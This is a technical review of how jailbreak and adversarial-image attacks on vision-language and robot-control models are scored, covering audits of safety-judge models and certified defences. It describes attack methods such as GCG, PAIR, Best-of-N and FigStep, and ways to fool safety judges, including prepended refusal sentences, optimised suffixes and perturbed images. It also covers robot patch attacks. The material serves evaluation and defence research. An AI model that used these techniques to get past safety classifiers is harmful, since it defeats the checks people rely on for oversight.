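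Gupta and colleagues argue that an image, though an input, acts more like a change to the language model's representations, because it arrives through a connector that each vision-language model learns separately. They found that no two models they compared represented pictures similarly just after the connector. When they skipped the connector and optimised the representation that enters the language model, the jailbreaks transferred. Text jailbreaks also transferred between models of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues had tested, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Both studies had a similar goal and type of judge, so these probably don't explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer.

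This account probably also fits description-changing attacks. M-Attack and similar methods aim at the image encoder, which comes before the connector. If the assistant's encoder also represents the altered picture similarly to the target picture, the assistant's own connector can pass on the false content as usual. By contrast, a jailbreak optimised through the whole model can depend on one connector's quirks, which would explain why sharing an encoder didn't help in the 2024 tests.

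Differences in scoring explain some disagreements among jailbreak studies, but probably little of the contrast between jailbreaks and attacks that change how a model describes an image. Schaeffer and colleagues used a graded rating, which would have registered partial compliance, and compared it with the rating for the starting image. For attacks on descriptions, a similarity threshold of 0.3 is lenient, but weak attacks rarely passed it on commercial assistants, while M-Attack often did.

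The goal may still make jailbreaks harder, since the attacker has to overcome refusal training as well as mislead the model about a picture. But it doesn't make transfer impossible. FigStep, a method that puts the harmful request into the picture as readable text, uses no gradients and reached 66.5% on SafeBench across the same five models. None of these studies applied one method to both goals, so how much the goal matters is unknown.

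## Audits of judge models

Most of the jailbreak success rates above are based on judge models' labels. Several audits in 2026 compared such judges with human labels, and the results ranged from 95% accuracy to little better than chance. Much of that range comes from how the auditors chose the answers for people to label. Most of the evidence concerns models that take only text, but it is also relevant to image attacks because the judge usually reads a written answer in both cases.

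### The coin-flip audit

The largest audit, with 6,642 human-labelled answers, is by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that comes with its own trained judge, and put them to four open text models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks:

- direct prompting, which sends the unchanged request repeatedly;
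- GCG, the gradient-based search for a string to add to the request;
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search;
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request;
- Best-of-N, or BoN, which makes small random changes to the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful.

People graded each answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and grades of 3 or more counted as harmful. They graded the model's willingness to help, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

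Developers validate judges on answers unlike those in attack studies, so the paper predicted that the judges would struggle. It describes three differences. Attack shift means that an attack can distort the answer, for example by making it rambling or garbled. Model shift means that each model has its own style, which may be unlike anything the judge has seen. Data shift means that some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

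The main test used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges were right 57% of the time according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the model under attack. On answers to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

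Moving the judges' thresholds wouldn't have helped much. When JailJudge scored Llama's answers, a random harmful answer scored higher than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

### What the filter left out

These accuracies cover only answers that another judge, the trained version of StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only those answers to save money, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling thousands of refusals reveals little. But the filter also removed the answers that are easiest to judge.

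Suppose an experiment produces 9,000 plain refusals and 1,000 answers that a filter flags, and half of the flagged answers are harmful. A second judge gets 99% of the refusals right but can only guess on the flagged answers. An auditor could truthfully report the judge's accuracy as 50% on the flagged answers or 94% on all 10,000.

The filter also leaves recall unmeasured, because nobody labelled the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The audit tests the four judges only on answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful.

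The paper's summary of its labels swaps two percentages, giving the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts fit the paper's report that there were fewer answers at each higher grade of harm. StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were therefore right only about 22% of the time in this sample.

That low precision is the audit's most important result for attack studies. BoN searches thousands of answers for one that a judge will flag, so the flagged answers determine its success rate.

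### Correcting for precision

To estimate how much the judge's false alarms inflated each attack's success rate, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied that rate by the judge's precision on the attack. In one case, BoN had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. This is good evidence that BoN accumulates false alarms, but the new ranking is less certain.

The success rate is a share of goals, but the judge's precision is a share of flagged answers. Multiplying the two gives the right correction if each goal counted as a success has only one flagged answer. If a goal has several, the chance that at least one is a real success can be much higher than the precision. With a precision of 20% and independent errors, that chance is 20% for one flagged answer, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

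Second, the corrected ranking can still be wrong if the judge misses more real successes for one attack than for another.

In the same audit, human grades of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as an attack continued, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently. The filter probably explains part of this, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, because it had already removed the refusals that an attack has to overcome first.

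### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

If several judges agree, it is tempting to conclude that they are right. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a score for agreement. If a fraction $p$ of the judges call an answer harmful, the score is

$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

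Judges often make the same mistakes. Three of the four had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, but they were right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, these accuracies would be about the same as the overall ones. The filter may strengthen this effect, since StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in the set, and other judges may misjudge them for the same reason.

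In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), three judge models rated answers from vision-language models and agreed unanimously in 84.3% of 3,975 cases. When the judges could not settle on a rating, the study used the lowest one, and it describes the result as a strict lower bound on attack success. This rule guards against one judge rating too high, but if all three raise the same false alarm, the lowest rating is wrong too.

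### The same answers scored from 3% to 53%

A second audit, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), used human labels of harmful and harmless answers without such a filter. The 596 answers came from text models, and three people had labelled each one as part of HarmBench. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small open models that Gao prompted to classify each answer by whether it complied with the request.

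The published precision and recall imply that 270 of the answers, or 45.3%, were harmful. These figures give the attack success rate that each judge would report for the same outputs. The last column shows that rate multiplied by the judge's precision, following Schwinn and colleagues.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate | Corrected for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
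| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Human majority | | | 45.3% | |

A reader who saw only the first and last judges' figures would think one set of attacks was about 18 times as successful as the other. Correcting for precision works well for the classifier, which finds nearly every harmful answer, but it makes the other three estimates worse because those judges mainly err by missing harmful answers.

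This problem is hard to see from accuracy alone. Qwen2.5-3B was right 57.1% of the time, but a judge that called every answer harmless would have been right 54.7% of the time.

The prompted judges were small models from 2024, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so their low recall is weak evidence about current large models. The classifier also had an advantage, because the answers came from the set its developers had used to validate it. Its accuracy was 90.1% here but as low as 45% on the filtered answers in the first audit. An accuracy figure for a judge therefore means little without a description of the answers it judged.

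Newer judges can also disagree widely. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of jailbreaks spread over several messages, compared two recently released judges and found that the attack success rates they measured differed by about 30% for each of two text models.

### Changing the verdict without changing the harm

Gao also tested whether adding harmless text to an answer could change a judge model's verdict after it had correctly classified the answer as harmful. The additions, such as a polite introduction, a fictional frame or a sentence of refusal at the start, left the harmful text intact.

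| Judge | Harmful answers tested | Verdict changed by a refusal sentence | Verdict changed by any addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 38.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 87.5% | 100% |

The classifier resisted these additions but failed against an attacker with access to its weights. Gao used GCG to find a short string that, when added to the answer, made the classifier call it harmless. This worked on 21 of 30 answers within 50 steps, and a longer search might have worked on more.

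Two people then read 80 of the answers whose verdicts had changed. They disagreed on five at first, but eventually agreed that all 80 were still harmful. In two of those five, the refusal sentence had misled one reader as well.

These manipulations lower the measured success rate, whereas BoN raises it by searching for flagged answers. An attack study can therefore overstate success by searching for the judge's false alarms, and a defence study can understate it if the defended model learns to apologise before complying. Optimising against a judge's verdict is enough to cause either error, even without any intent to cheat.

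### Six evaluators compared

Judges differ partly because of their underlying models and partly because of their instructions and scoring procedures. To separate these effects, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran five published evaluators on the same model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and added the HarmBench classifier as a sixth. The answers they judged again came from text models.

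On the first set of 400 answers, which included refusals, JADES was the most accurate evaluator, at 92.3%. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. StrongREJECT's instructions, under which the judge model checks for a refusal and then grades the content, reached 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3%. Evaluators that gave a single overall verdict did worse.

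The second set contained 330 answers and no refusals, and people had labelled 73 of the answers (22.1%) as successful jailbreaks. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that were right, fell for most evaluators, as expected without refusals, which are easy negatives. The JailbreakBench evaluator, one of those that ask for a single verdict, had 85.5% accuracy but only 64.7% precision. The published figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them false alarms, and missed 18 successes. Its reported success rate would be 25.8%, not far from the true 22.1%, because the missed successes offset 18 of the false alarms.

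JADES reached 95.2% accuracy on the second set and would have reported 23.3%. The researchers who built the first set also developed JADES, so its lead on that set might reflect shared assumptions about what counts as a success. Its lead on the second set is better evidence because the developers of another evaluator built that set.

Mu's results also help explain the coin-flip audit. Both the second set and the filtered set lacked most easy refusals, and about 22% of the answers in each were harmful. But on a version of Mu's second set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the JailbreakBench evaluator would be right about 82% of the time. Removing refusals therefore doesn't by itself lower judges' accuracy to chance. More likely, accuracy fell that low because the audit used negatives that a judge had already misclassified, some of those negatives came from thousands of attempts,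 and the judges were older.

### MUSE and the border between partial and full compliance

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept text and images, some of which also accept audio and video. Their attacks delivered requests as text, pictures of text, speech or video, and did not use small changes to pixels. The judge read only the goal and the written answer. To choose a judge, they had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 classify the same 190 answers with the same instructions. GPT-4o found full compliance in 12.1% of the answers and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%.

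GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agreed on 83.7% of the answers overall. They disagreed on whether 14 answers fully complied, and GPT-4o gave the harsher verdict every time. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the judge, partly because GPT-4o also wrote the attacks and was one of the models under attack.

Even GPT-5.2 judged attacks successful more often than people did. In a human check of 140 answers, people agreed with only 29 of its 50 verdicts of full compliance, a precision of 58%. Its measured recall of 94% is probably too high, because the sample deliberately included many answers that GPT-5.2 had flagged and few that it hadn't, which left few chances to find successful attacks it had missed.

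Sampling by the judge's verdict also affects measured accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right about full compliance in roughly 84% of the sample. When Wang, Lin and colleagues weighted the answers to match the mix in the whole experiment, accuracy rose to 98%, mainly because refusals are common and easy to judge. Precision stayed at 58% because reweighting the groups doesn't change the share of flags that were correct.

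Refusals can inflate agreement between judges. In one check, GPT-5.2 and WildGuard, an independent classifier, agreed on 98.3% of answers to direct requests, which the tested models nearly always refused. The two agreed on 62.1% of answers from conversations with several turns.

People also disagreed about what counted as full compliance. When two people labelled 50 answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.56 for full compliance and 0.69 when partial compliance also counted. MUSE therefore reports the attack success rate under both criteria. For one attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 13% under the stricter criterion and 49% under the looser one, a difference far larger than most sampling errors.

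### Whether the judge should see the picture

For attacks that use images, testers can show the judge the altered picture, the unaltered one or neither. Showing it the altered picture is risky because the judge may contain an image encoder much like that of the attacked model. If the perturbation makes the model misidentify a golden retriever as a cat, the judge may make the same mistake, accept "A cat lying on grass" as correct and record a successful attack as a failure. This error is most likely for attacks that transfer well between models, so those attacks may look weaker than they are.

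*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) measured how far an altered picture can mislead a judge by attacking Meta's own safety classifier on 100 harmful conversations, with full access to its weights.

| Perturbation budget | Harmful requests judged safe | Harmful answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| No effective limit (255/255) | 82% | 27% |

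The classifier was much harder to fool about answers, which Chi and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the answer's text. A judge of harmfulness can often detect dangerous instructions from the text alone, but checking whether a description is true requires the picture, so a judge that checks truth lacks this protection.

A judge that reads only text isn't exposed to the image perturbation, but it also can't check a description against the image. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* uses such a judge to compare descriptions of the clean and perturbed images. If the second description adds a red ball, for example, the judge can notice the difference but can't tell whether the ball is in the scene, because the first description may have left it out.

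Judging harm can also require seeing the image. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks "Should I jump in front of this?" and attaches a picture of a train. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash as judges with and without the picture, and with and without a human-written reference answer. Reference answers brought the judges closer to human verdicts, but the judges still missed many unsafe answers. People also found the task harder with pictures, with a weighted kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.81 for text alone.

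In an attack study, the tester always has the unaltered picture and can show it to the judge, so the perturbation doesn't affect the judge, but the judge can still misread the picture. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, lowered their scores when errors were inserted into good answers, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador. In some settings the judges missed more than half of the errors, and they often overlooked invented details that contradicted the picture. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

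The judges did better when they had to choose between the good and the faulty answer, shown side by side. Attack studies could use this method because they have a clean answer to pair with every attacked one. Testers would need to run each comparison in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, to cancel out a preference for the first or second answer.

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) asked vision-language judges to label a piece of text and ignore the unaltered image that accompanied it, but the image still changed some of their labels. This is a reason to leave the image out when the question concerns only the text.

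Another approach is to give the judge a human-written description of the scene instead of the image. In *EviSafe* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge receives only this description and the model's answer. Its main verdicts matched human ones in 92.5% of 200 cases, with a kappa of 0.89. The judge has some information about the scene without being exposed to perturbations in the image. However, people have to annotate every image, and the judge can't check details they left out.

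### Testing whether a judge uses the picture

A tester who does show the judge a picture will want to know whether it makes a difference. One test edits the picture so that a false statement about it becomes true, then checks whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, define a score of this kind as

$$\text{VGS}=\Pr[\text{verdict changes after the edit}]-\Pr[\text{verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding}]$$

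A judge that ignores the picture scores 0, but so can one that processes the picture and misses the edit. To distinguish these cases, Khanbayov and Kurban add a second test on the original picture, in which the judge has to rate a correct explanation above one with a visual error. A judge that can't see the picture should succeed at most half the time.

On one set of questions, Llama 3.2 Vision passed this second test every time but had a VGS of 0. A tester who used only the first test would have rejected a judge that could read the pictures. However, that set had only 22 questions, and over four sets the model averaged 48% on the second test, no better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, averaged 87% on the second test and a VGS of 0.70.

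### Attacks aimed at multimodal judges

Wang, Pang and colleagues (June 2026) attacked judges that rate pictures for quality or safety in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*. These judges don't score another model's answers, but the results show how strongly a verdict can depend on pixels that an attacker controls. The attack optimises the picture so that an open model answers "Yes" to simple questions about desirable content and represents the picture internally in a similar way to highly rated ones. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

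The attack had a large effect on open judges. With one short set of instructions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave unsafe pictures an average safety score of 27.9 out of 100 before the attack and 83.3 after it. Random noise of the same size raised the score only to 33.1. Under the same instructions, LLaVA-1.5's average score rose only from 78.1 to 80.3, but it had already rated the unsafe pictures as fairly safe.

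Attacks transferred less well to larger judges. The next table shows ratings of how well pictures matched their descriptions under an attack computed on the 7B model.

| Judge | Original | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 83.4 | 83.1 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.8 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | not reported | 84.6 |

Under the attack, the scores GPT-5 gave rose by only 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points with three sets of instructions, and random noise alone moved some of the open judges' scores by about as much. Wang, Pang and colleagues describe the attack as successfully deceiving GPT-5, but these results give little reason to think that it can manipulate that model. The study is strong evidence against using an open judge on pictures that an attacker computed with that judge or a closely related model.

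### Remedies

The most useful remedy is to have people label a sample of the study's own answers, because most other remedies depend on such labels. The sample should include both answers that the judge flagged and answers it didn't, and the tester must then weight each group by its size in the full set of answers.

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 answers. People read 100 of the flagged answers and find 80 real successes, then read 100 of the others and find 10. Based on only the answers people read, the judge's recall seems to be 80 out of 90, or 89%. But the full set should contain about 160 successes among the 200 flagged answers and 80 among the other 800, which lowers recall to 67%. The true success rate is then about 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 29%, compared with the judge's 20%.

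The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows why audits should include answers that the judges did not flag. People labelled 600 answers, some flagged by the automated judges and some not. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If people had read only the flagged answers, they would have found about 96% of the verdicts correct and might have concluded that the judges were nearly perfect.

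For image jailbreaks, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used 250 human labels to check a comparison of four attack conditions. The study sampled heavily near the judge's threshold, where errors are most likely, and then weighted the results. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones shifted the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, so the gap between two conditions could change by as much as 10.6 points, but the main ordering of the conditions stayed the same. Comparisons need this kind of check, although only one person did the labelling here.

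Human labels also have limits, because they depend on the labelling guide. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) audited a judge on text models and found that it labelled many answers as compliance that people labelled as refusals. After the first round, the researchers had added a rule to the guide that an answer in the requested form but without the requested content counts as a refusal. A different rule would have changed the judge's apparent error rate. People may agree more easily when the question is simpler, as in the validation of VISTA, where they decided only whether a description matched a target.

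Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first. This helps if the judge's errors are independent, but the number required must grow with the number of attempts. For a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed answers, requiring two flagged answers instead of one cuts the false success rate from 39.5% to 8.9% over 50 attempts, but only from 98% to 90% over 392. If the judge tends to misclassify answers about a particular topic, many flags may all be wrong for the same reason.

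An auditor can use the labels to correct the judge's total. Multiplying the total by the judge's precision suits a judge with high recall, such as the HarmBench classifier in Gao's audit. The Rogan-Gladen correction also accounts for missed successes, but for Gao's weakest judge it would turn a one-point error in the judged rate into an error of about 19 points.

Fiedler compared this correction with an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

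$$\hat\alpha=\bar z+\lambda\,(r_{\text{unlabelled}}-r_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar z$ is the success rate that people found in the labelled sample, and the two $r$ terms are the success rates that the judge found in the unlabelled and labelled answers. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the judge's results can change the estimate, and a useless judge should get a weight near zero. In Fiedler's simulations on comparing two models, the intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with poor judges. The older correction, with error rates shared between the models, could do worse than no correction. The drawback of PPI++ is that people have to label answers from every model in the comparison.

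The last option is to use only goals that judges handle well. Schwinn and colleagues kept the 41 of their 100 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to only 70%. They call this benchmark ReliableBench. The gain may be smaller on new answers because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. Dropping requests also changes which goals the success rate covers. If subtle propaganda is dropped because it is hard to judge, a model that writes it freely will look safer than it is.

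## Scoring decisions instead of text

Testers need judges to interpret a model's free-text answers. Some experiments avoid this by scoring what the answer leads to, such as whether a robot puts a bowl on a plate. Others sort the answers into a few fixed classes, which makes it possible to prove that no small change to the image can alter the result.

### Robots that fail without an attack

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm based on a camera image and an instruction. Researchers often test it in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The simulator checks whether the robot completed the task, so nobody has to judge a text answer.

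*When Alignment Fails*, the November 2025 study of OpenVLA, altered the robot's pictures, its instructions or both. It used the failure rate (one minus the task success rate) as the attack success rate, so tasks the robot would have failed without an attack also count as successful attacks.

The study gives no failure rate for unaltered inputs, but *SpatialVLA* (2025) and *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) both do, for versions of OpenVLA trained on the LIBERO tasks. The table shows these rates alongside the failure rates under two of the attacks.

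| Task set | No attack (two studies) | Gaussian noise | Vaguer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1–15.3% | 21.4% | 40.5% |
| Object | 11.6–12.0% | 86.7% | 43.3% |
| Goal | 20.8–26.9% | 19.1% | 36.7% |
| Long | 46.3–48.1% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Vaguer wording adds few failures on the Long tasks, where the robot fails half the time with it and almost as often without it. On the Goal tasks, the failure rate with noise is lower than both clean rates.

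A better measure is the share of runs that fail under attack among those that would otherwise have succeeded. Testers can measure it directly by starting the robot from the same position with and without the attack. If they have only the failure rate without an attack, $F_0$, and the rate with it, $F_A$, the correction used for chance floors still gives a lower bound:

$$\Pr[\text{fails under attack}\mid\text{succeeds without it}]\;\ge\;\frac{F_A-F_0}{1-F_0}$$

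The two sides are equal if every run that fails without the attack also fails with it. For vaguer wording on the Long tasks, a clean failure rate of 48.1% gives (0.500 − 0.481)/0.519, or about 4%, and a rate of 46.3% gives about 7%. The correction doesn't change the result for the strongest attack in the study, a patch on the robot's arm that caused every run to fail.

These baselines are rough because the studies used different settings. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) stopped each run after 200 steps, while *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) allowed 520 on the Long tasks. A shorter limit can only add failures, so the clean failure rate may have been even higher in *When Alignment Fails*.

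That study also reports only five runs per task, or 50 per set. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the model, used 1,500 runs for each LIBERO figure. With 50 runs, the 95% interval around a 50% failure rate is about 37% to 63%, which includes both clean rates. Some of the printed figures, such as 21.43%, can't come from 50 runs.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, OpenVLA succeeded 80% of the time at putting a book in a caddy but only 12% of the time at putting two moka pots on a stove. If every moka pot run failed under attack, the attack would score 100%, although 88% of those runs would have failed without it.

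### Harmless patches as a control

Even an unoptimised patch in the camera image can disrupt a robot, so a fair test compares the attack with both a clean image and an image containing an unoptimised patch. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense* includes both baselines in its tests of π0, another robot model. The last two columns give the corrected results, one column for each baseline.

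| Task set | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch | Corrected for no patch | Corrected for random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 3.5% | 4.0% | 29.8% | 27% | 27% |
| Object | 2.3% | 4.3% | 39.5% | 38% | 37% |
| Goal | 12.0% | 17.5% | 44.3% | 37% | 32% |
| Long | 40.8% | 51.9% | 70.7% | 51% | 39% |

The raw failure rate is more than twice as high on the Long tasks as on the Spatial ones. After the random-patch correction, the rates are 39% on Long and 27% on Spatial, so most of the raw difference comes from the Long tasks being hard and easily disturbed.

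A model can fail nearly as often with a harmless control patch as under a weak attack. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a related model failed 14.5% of runs with no patch, 20.8% with a harmless one and 26.0% under one of the weaker attacks. On the Long tasks, it failed 41.4% of runs with the harmless patch and 42.0% under that attack.

### Failing the task or doing the attacker's task

A failed task counts only as an untargeted success, because the robot may have failed in a way the attacker didn't choose, such as dropping a bowl. *AttackVLA* (2025) therefore reports separately how often the robot fails the task, stands still throughout, and carries out a sequence of actions that the attacker chose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also reports the share of steps at which the robot made the attacker's chosen movement. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models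 in Robotics* (2026) gives partial credit to attacks that only delay the robot.

The clearest measure of targeted attacks comes from attacking the instruction instead of the image. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the robot failed its own task and completed the attacker's. They tested attacks only in episodes where the robot could do both tasks when plainly asked. This excludes ordinary failures and targets the robot could never have reached.

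The attack succeeded on OpenVLA in 91.8% of the qualifying episodes. OpenVLA did its own task in 76.5% of all episodes and the attacker's in 69.4%, so it did both, and the episode qualified, in between 46% and 69% of them. Over all episodes, the attack's success rate would be roughly 42% to 64%. The 91.8% figure measures the attack better, while the 42% to 64% range is closer to how often an attacker would get the chosen result from this robot.

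### One driving attack scored three ways

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, applied text scores and outcome scores to the same attack. They covered a simulated car with an optimised texture and showed pictures of it to Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving. They scored the answers in three ways:

- word overlap with the clean answers, averaged over three standard scores, where 1 is a perfect match;
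- ratings out of 10 from language models such as GPT-4, where the clean answers get 10;
- the attack's success rate in planning, prediction and perception scenarios.

The table compares the paper's texture with a random one and four earlier attacks. The last column is the plain average of the three scenario rates. The paper gives 22% for DAS, which doesn't match the average of its three rates.

| Texture | Word overlap | Judge's rating | Scenario success |
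|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.60 | 8.2 | 0% |
| FCA | 0.57 | 8.4 | 18% |
| DAS | 0.55 | 7.9 | 19% |
| DGA | 0.53 | 8.1 | 19% |
| RAUCA | 0.48 | 7.1 | 24% |
| Kong and colleagues | 0.41 | 4.3 | 54% |

All three measures rank the same attack strongest and the same one second, but their other rankings mostly differ. The judge rated the answers under FCA as closer to the clean answers than those under the random texture were, even though FCA succeeded in 18% of scenarios and the random texture in none.

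The three measures also differ in how much of the attack's effect a random texture can reproduce. The random texture caused about two thirds as much loss in word overlap as the new attack and about a third as much loss in the judge's rating, but no scenario failures. Word overlap therefore mostly registered changes that did not affect the driving decision, and the scenario rate is the most informative of the three.

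The 54% averages quite different results for planning (78%), prediction (56%) and perception (28%). The paper's main text doesn't give the number of scenarios or the rule for counting one as a success, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. The scores also measure only the model's answers, not whether a wrong driving plan would lead to a crash.

### Randomized smoothing

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound that also covers attacks nobody has thought of. The method that scales best to large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. It works as follows:

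1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common class as the answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If $p$ is above one half, report the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

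Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. Changing the image by less than $R$ in ℓ2 norm cannot alter the majority class.

The proof rests on the fact that a small change $\delta$ to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a class that covers nearly all of the old cloud must also cover much of the new one. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ separates the classes. The probability of the original class then falls to

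$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument assumes nothing about the network, and Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius is possible from $p$ alone.

The noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and its label was both correct and certified to at least that radius for 49%. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

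### Turning answers into classes

Smoothing needs classes, and if every distinct wording were a class, hardly any answer would win a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this with an oracle, a second model that assigns each answer to a class. They describe three versions:

- For content moderation, the oracle labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
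- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open", the commands are the classes and the oracle only corrects typing errors.
- For open answers, the oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones and either adds it to a group with the same meaning or starts a new group.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of a picture with σ = 0.5 and asks the same harmful question about each one, and the oracle labels 990 of the answers harmless. With 99.9% confidence, at least 97.6% of all such copies would get an answer labeled harmless. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.976)\approx1.98$, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.98, or about 0.99.

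More samples give a larger radius, because they bring the lower bound $p$ closer to the observed share. If all $n$ answers fall into one class, the 99.9% lower bound is $0.001^{1/n}$, which gives these radii for σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

So using a hundred times as many samples only about doubles the radius. Seferis and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the general case, in which the radius from $n$ samples is $1-1.64\,z/\sqrt{n}$ times the ideal radius, with $z\approx3.29$ at this confidence level.

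They tested the rule on LLaVA-1.6, using the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' jailbreak study and Gemma 2 as the oracle. On average, the radius from 100 samples was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 and half of the radius from 10,000, close to the figures in the table. Certifying one picture on four data-centre GPUs took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000.

### What the oracle has to get right

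The model and the oracle together form a classifier, so the certificate always holds for the oracle's majority label. A claim about whether the answers really are harmless needs a further assumption. Seferis and colleagues assume two classes and an oracle that makes mistakes equally often in both directions, with a probability $e$ below one half. If $q$ is the share of answers that the oracle puts in the majority class, the true share is

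$$\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with equal error rates. These mistakes pull the observed share towards 50%, so when $q$ is above one half, the true share is at least $q$. Testers who don't know $e$ can therefore use the oracle's counts without correction. Putting an estimate of $e$ into the formula is riskier, because it enlarges the radius, and the larger radius is unjustified if the oracle makes fewer mistakes than estimated. In the example, assuming an error of 2% would raise the radius from 0.99 to 1.32.

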